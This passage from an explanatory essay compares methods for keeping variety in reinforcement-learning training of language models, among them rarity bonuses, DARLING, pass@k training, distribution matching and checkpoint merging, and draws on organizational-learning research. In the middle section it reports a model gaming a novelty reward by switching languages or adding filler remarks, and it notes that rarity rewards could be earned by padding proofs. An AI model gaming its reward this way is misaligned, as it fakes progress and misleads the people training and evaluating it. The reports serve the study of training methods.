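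The bonus also counts answers rather than methods. Every correct way of computing 17 × 24 ends in 408, so a rarely used method earns nothing extra when it succeeds. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) looked at the rarity of the whole solution instead. They used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The training almost never raised the probability of the correct proofs that were initially least likely. With 512 attempts per theorem, the trained model did worse than the model it started from.

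One remedy ranks the 32 proofs in a group by probability and reduces the reward for correct ones, by 25 percent for the most likely and by less than 1 percent for the least likely. In one pass through 9,600 theorems, the untrained model proved 7,707, and with ordinary GRPO it proved 7,860. With the new reward and a stronger KL penalty, it proved 8,023, though the trained model was slightly worse when it had only one or two attempts. The stronger penalty alone prevented the loss of coverage but brought no substantial gain.

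Making two updates per batch, with the stronger KL penalty but without the new reward, worked almost as well and proved 8,008. He and colleagues think the first update pushes the likely proofs to their clipping limit, so the second works on the rest. In Jin and colleagues' runs, however, extra updates lowered coverage. The stronger penalty may explain the difference, but neither team tested that. The second update lengthened each training step from about 190 seconds to 260.

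Rarity is an imperfect sign of a new method. Every extra token lowers a proof's probability, so a model rewarded for rare proofs could earn more reward by padding them.

### Rewards for a different meaning

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DARLING, which also works for tasks with many good answers. A classifier judges whether two answers mean the same thing. DARLING then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun, those two each keep two thirds of their score, and the other two keep their full score. A bad joke gains little from being unique, because its quality score is low.

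The table shows variety on *NoveltyBench* and how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred a model's answers to those of a standard competitor.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Llama 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 70B, before training | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Llama 70B, GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
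| Llama 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Reward training evidently doesn't have to make open-ended answers uniform. But DARLING also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and removing that division from plain GRPO was enough to raise the 8B model's win rate to 52.6 percent, though it didn't increase variety. DARLING's classifier was also trained on the same human judgments as the one that scores *NoveltyBench*, so the training reward closely resembled the test. In a more independent check on four sets of math contest problems, DARLING beat GRPO by 3.5 points on pass@1 and 7.6 points on pass@128 with a 4B model, and by 1.9 and 10.2 points with a 14B model.

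Models can game a novelty reward. When the researchers measured difference by counting the four-word sequences that responses did not share, the 4B model often earned the reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Its pass@1 was 22.5 percent, compared with 23.4 for GRPO and 26.9 for DARLING. Benner's example of the company that counts patent applications shows the same problem.

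A better measure of difference reduces the problem but may not remove it. One test prompt asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets and said no explanation was needed. Before training, the 70B model answered "Amazon" four times out of four. After DARLING, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time adding several lines of reasons. The two Bellroy answers gave different reasons, which may help them count as different. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists other novelty scores, including some based on embeddings or the network's internal states, and these could have similar loopholes.

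### Rewarding success in several attempts

Training directly on pass@k avoids the need to define novelty. Suppose a model has a 0.8 chance of solving an easy problem and a 0.1 chance of solving a hard one.

| Improvement | Gain in pass@1 | Gain in pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, from 0.8 to 0.9 | 10 points | 0.15 points |
| Hard problem, from 0.1 to 0.2 | 10 points | 25 points |

With four attempts, the model almost always solves the easy problem already, so nearly all the credit moves to the hard one. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, give the general rule. Training on pass@k multiplies the ordinary update for each problem by

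k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

where p is the chance of success in one attempt. The factor here is 0.032 for the easy problem and 2.9 for the hard one, about 91 times as much. A gentler method called MaxRL maximizes the logarithm of the success rate, which *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* derives from training a model to match the distribution of its own correct answers. It multiplies each update by 1/p, so the hard problem's factor is only eight times the easy one's.

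Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, put answers into groups of k and gave each answer the best reward in its group. Reusing the same answers in several random groups worked about as well as sampling new ones, with a quarter of the theoretical compute. They also derived a formula that averages over all possible groups. With eight answers and k at 4, once five answers are correct, every possible group contains a correct one, so the model stops training on that problem.

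In their runs, pass@k kept rising and pass@1 did not get worse, whereas ordinary training stalled. After further training, a 7B model outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on a set of puzzles.

Other teams have found that pass@k training lowers pass@1, and Barakat and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose an update raises the model's chance of solving a hard problem from 10 to 20 percent but, because the weights are shared, lowers its chance of solving an easy one from 80 to 60 percent. Average pass@4 rises from 67 to 78 percent, while average pass@1 falls from 45 to 40 percent.

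Barakat and colleagues' rule shows that pass@k training favors varied answers in only some of the cases where Chen and colleagues expect it to. For any single problem, the rule changes the size of the ordinary update but not its direction, so it doesn't protect method B if methods A and B are both always right. Pass@k training rewards using both methods only when different problems need different methods and the model can't tell which one to use.

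In the earlier example where A solves 80 percent of problems and B the other 20, a model that always uses A has a pass@1 and a pass@4 of 80 percent. The mixture with the highest pass@4 uses A 61 percent of the time, which raises pass@4 to 95 percent and lowers pass@1 to 57 percent. March's competition for first place involves the same trade-off.

### Matching a distribution

Developers can also decide how often the model should use each answer and train it toward those proportions. In the version by Li and Li (2026), in *LAD*, the target is

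target probability ∝ old probability × exp(advantage / η)

where η controls how strongly the target favors better answers. This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, but the training takes a different path. The push on an answer weakens as its probability nears the target, even if its advantage is still large.

Li and Li tested this on a choice among 50 options with three peaks in value. LAD learned all three peaks, while GRPO put its probability on a single option. They gave GRPO a KL penalty that made its theoretical optimum the same as LAD's, so GRPO converged before reaching the optimum of its own objective. FlowRL, a similar method from 2025, did not fully reproduce the peaks either.

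The differences were smaller for language models. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7B Qwen model averaged 37.3 percent with both GRPO and FlowRL and 40.1 percent with LAD. Pass@32 was 63.1 percent with FlowRL and 65.8 percent with LAD. On a programming benchmark, pass@16 was between 51 and 52 percent for all three methods. Li and Li were testing their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

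Matching a distribution prevents the loss of some methods but doesn't bring a neglected one back into use. If A and B have equal advantages, the target keeps their odds at 6 to 1. A method that never appears among the samples is never assigned an advantage.

### Keeping more than one model

The way to use several models that takes the least compute is to save earlier versions of the same one. He and colleagues cite work by Dang and colleagues (2025), who reduced the loss of coverage by averaging a trained model's weights with those of an early checkpoint.

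A rough calculation shows how averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint is likely to reduce accuracy. Suppose methods A and B are correct and C is wrong. The early checkpoint uses A, B and C 60, 10 and 30 percent of the time, and the late one uses them 96, 3 and 1 percent of the time. If averaging the weights also averaged the logits, which is only approximately true, the resulting model would use them about 87, 6 and 6 percent of the time. B's share would double, but C's would rise from 1 to 6 percent, so accuracy would fall from 99 to 94 percent.

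The closest organizational counterpart to averaging early and late checkpoints is March's mixture of slow and fast learners, because the early checkpoint keeps what the late one has dropped. However, the organizational code in March's model learns only from members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own, while averaging restores both good and bad behaviors.

WARP, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, trains several policies separately from one starting model, merges their weights, moves the result part of the way back toward the start and repeats the process. This resembles the partly isolated subgroups that did best in Fang, Lee and Schilling's simulations, but merging can dilute a discovery. If one of four policies uses method B 90 percent of the time and the others use it 1 percent of the time, averaging their logits gives about 5 percent. B would still appear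 in 35 percent of groups of eight answers, compared with 8 percent for each of the other three policies, so later training could build on it.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, copies the structure of isolated groups more closely. A language model proposes changes to computer programs, and an automatic check scores the results. The programs evolve on separate "islands," and the system periodically clears the weaker half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving one. The islands preserve variety among programs, but they all depend on the tendencies of the same language model, whose weights never change.

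Unlike turnover, fresh prompts add no source of disagreement, because the same policy answers them. They may help mainly by reducing repetition. In one of Song and colleagues' runs, the model was trained on each question about 47 times, and its coverage declined late in training. New worked solutions from another model are more like March's recruits. Cai and colleagues' models gained coverage from such solutions, but their teacher was stronger than its students, unlike March's recruits. A closer test would use a weaker teacher that makes different mistakes.

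| Remedy | Closest organizational counterpart | Test of the counterpart in model training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonuses for rare or different answers | Incentives to explore | Direct, with mostly good results | Scoring novelty, and the risk of gaming |
| Pass@k training | Taking risks to finish first | Direct, with mixed effects on pass@1 | Sometimes lower pass@1 |
| Averaging checkpoints | Slow and fast learners together | Resemblance only | Storing a checkpoint, and some accuracy |
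| Merging policies | Partly isolated subgroups | Resemblance only | A full training run for each policy |
| Islands of programs | Partly isolated subgroups | Same structure, but no training of the model | Many more samples |
| Solutions from another model | Turnover | Partial, with a stronger teacher | Running the teacher |

Distribution matching is missing from the table because it has no obvious organizational counterpart. Li and Li report that LAD uses about as much compute as GRPO. Training four policies, however, uses about four times as much compute as training one, so the fair comparison is a single policy with four times as many samples. Larger groups helped in some of Plyusov and colleagues' runs, and merging would have to help more than that to justify the extra compute.

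### A separate target for a new method

Some organizational remedies seem to have no tested equivalent in language-model training. To reproduce March's slow socialization, developers would need several models that learn slowly from a central one, while the central model learns quickly from those that outperform it. Companies can also judge a new unit by its own target instead of the main business's results, which Kodak failed to do.

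A separate target for each method would be easy to add to GRPO. The training program could compare each answer with the average for answers that used the same method, instead of the average for the whole group. The advantages within each method would then add up to zero, so the model would get no net push toward either method but could still improve at both.

In the earlier worked example, where the model starts by using the new method 20 percent of the time, the new method would catch up in about 130 steps instead of about a million. Meanwhile, the model would miss the quick rise toward 60 percent accuracy that comes from abandoning the new method.

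To test this, researchers could teach a small model two methods that a program can easily tell apart, such as solving problems in code and in plain language. They would use tasks on which the familiar method can't exceed 60 percent accuracy, while the new one starts at 5 percent but can pass 90. Some copies of the model would train with ordinary GRPO. Others would use separate averages for the two methods until the new one caught up, then switch to ordinary GRPO. Both groups would get the same number of samples, and each run would be repeated with several random seeds. The researchers would also run a version in which neither method can exceed 60 percent, to measure how much the protection hurts performance when the new method has no advantage.

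If only the protected copies passed 90 percent, that would be strong evidence that ordinary training had caught the unprotected copies in a competency trap. If the unprotected copies also passed 90 percent, practice with the old method had probably improved the skills needed for the new one.
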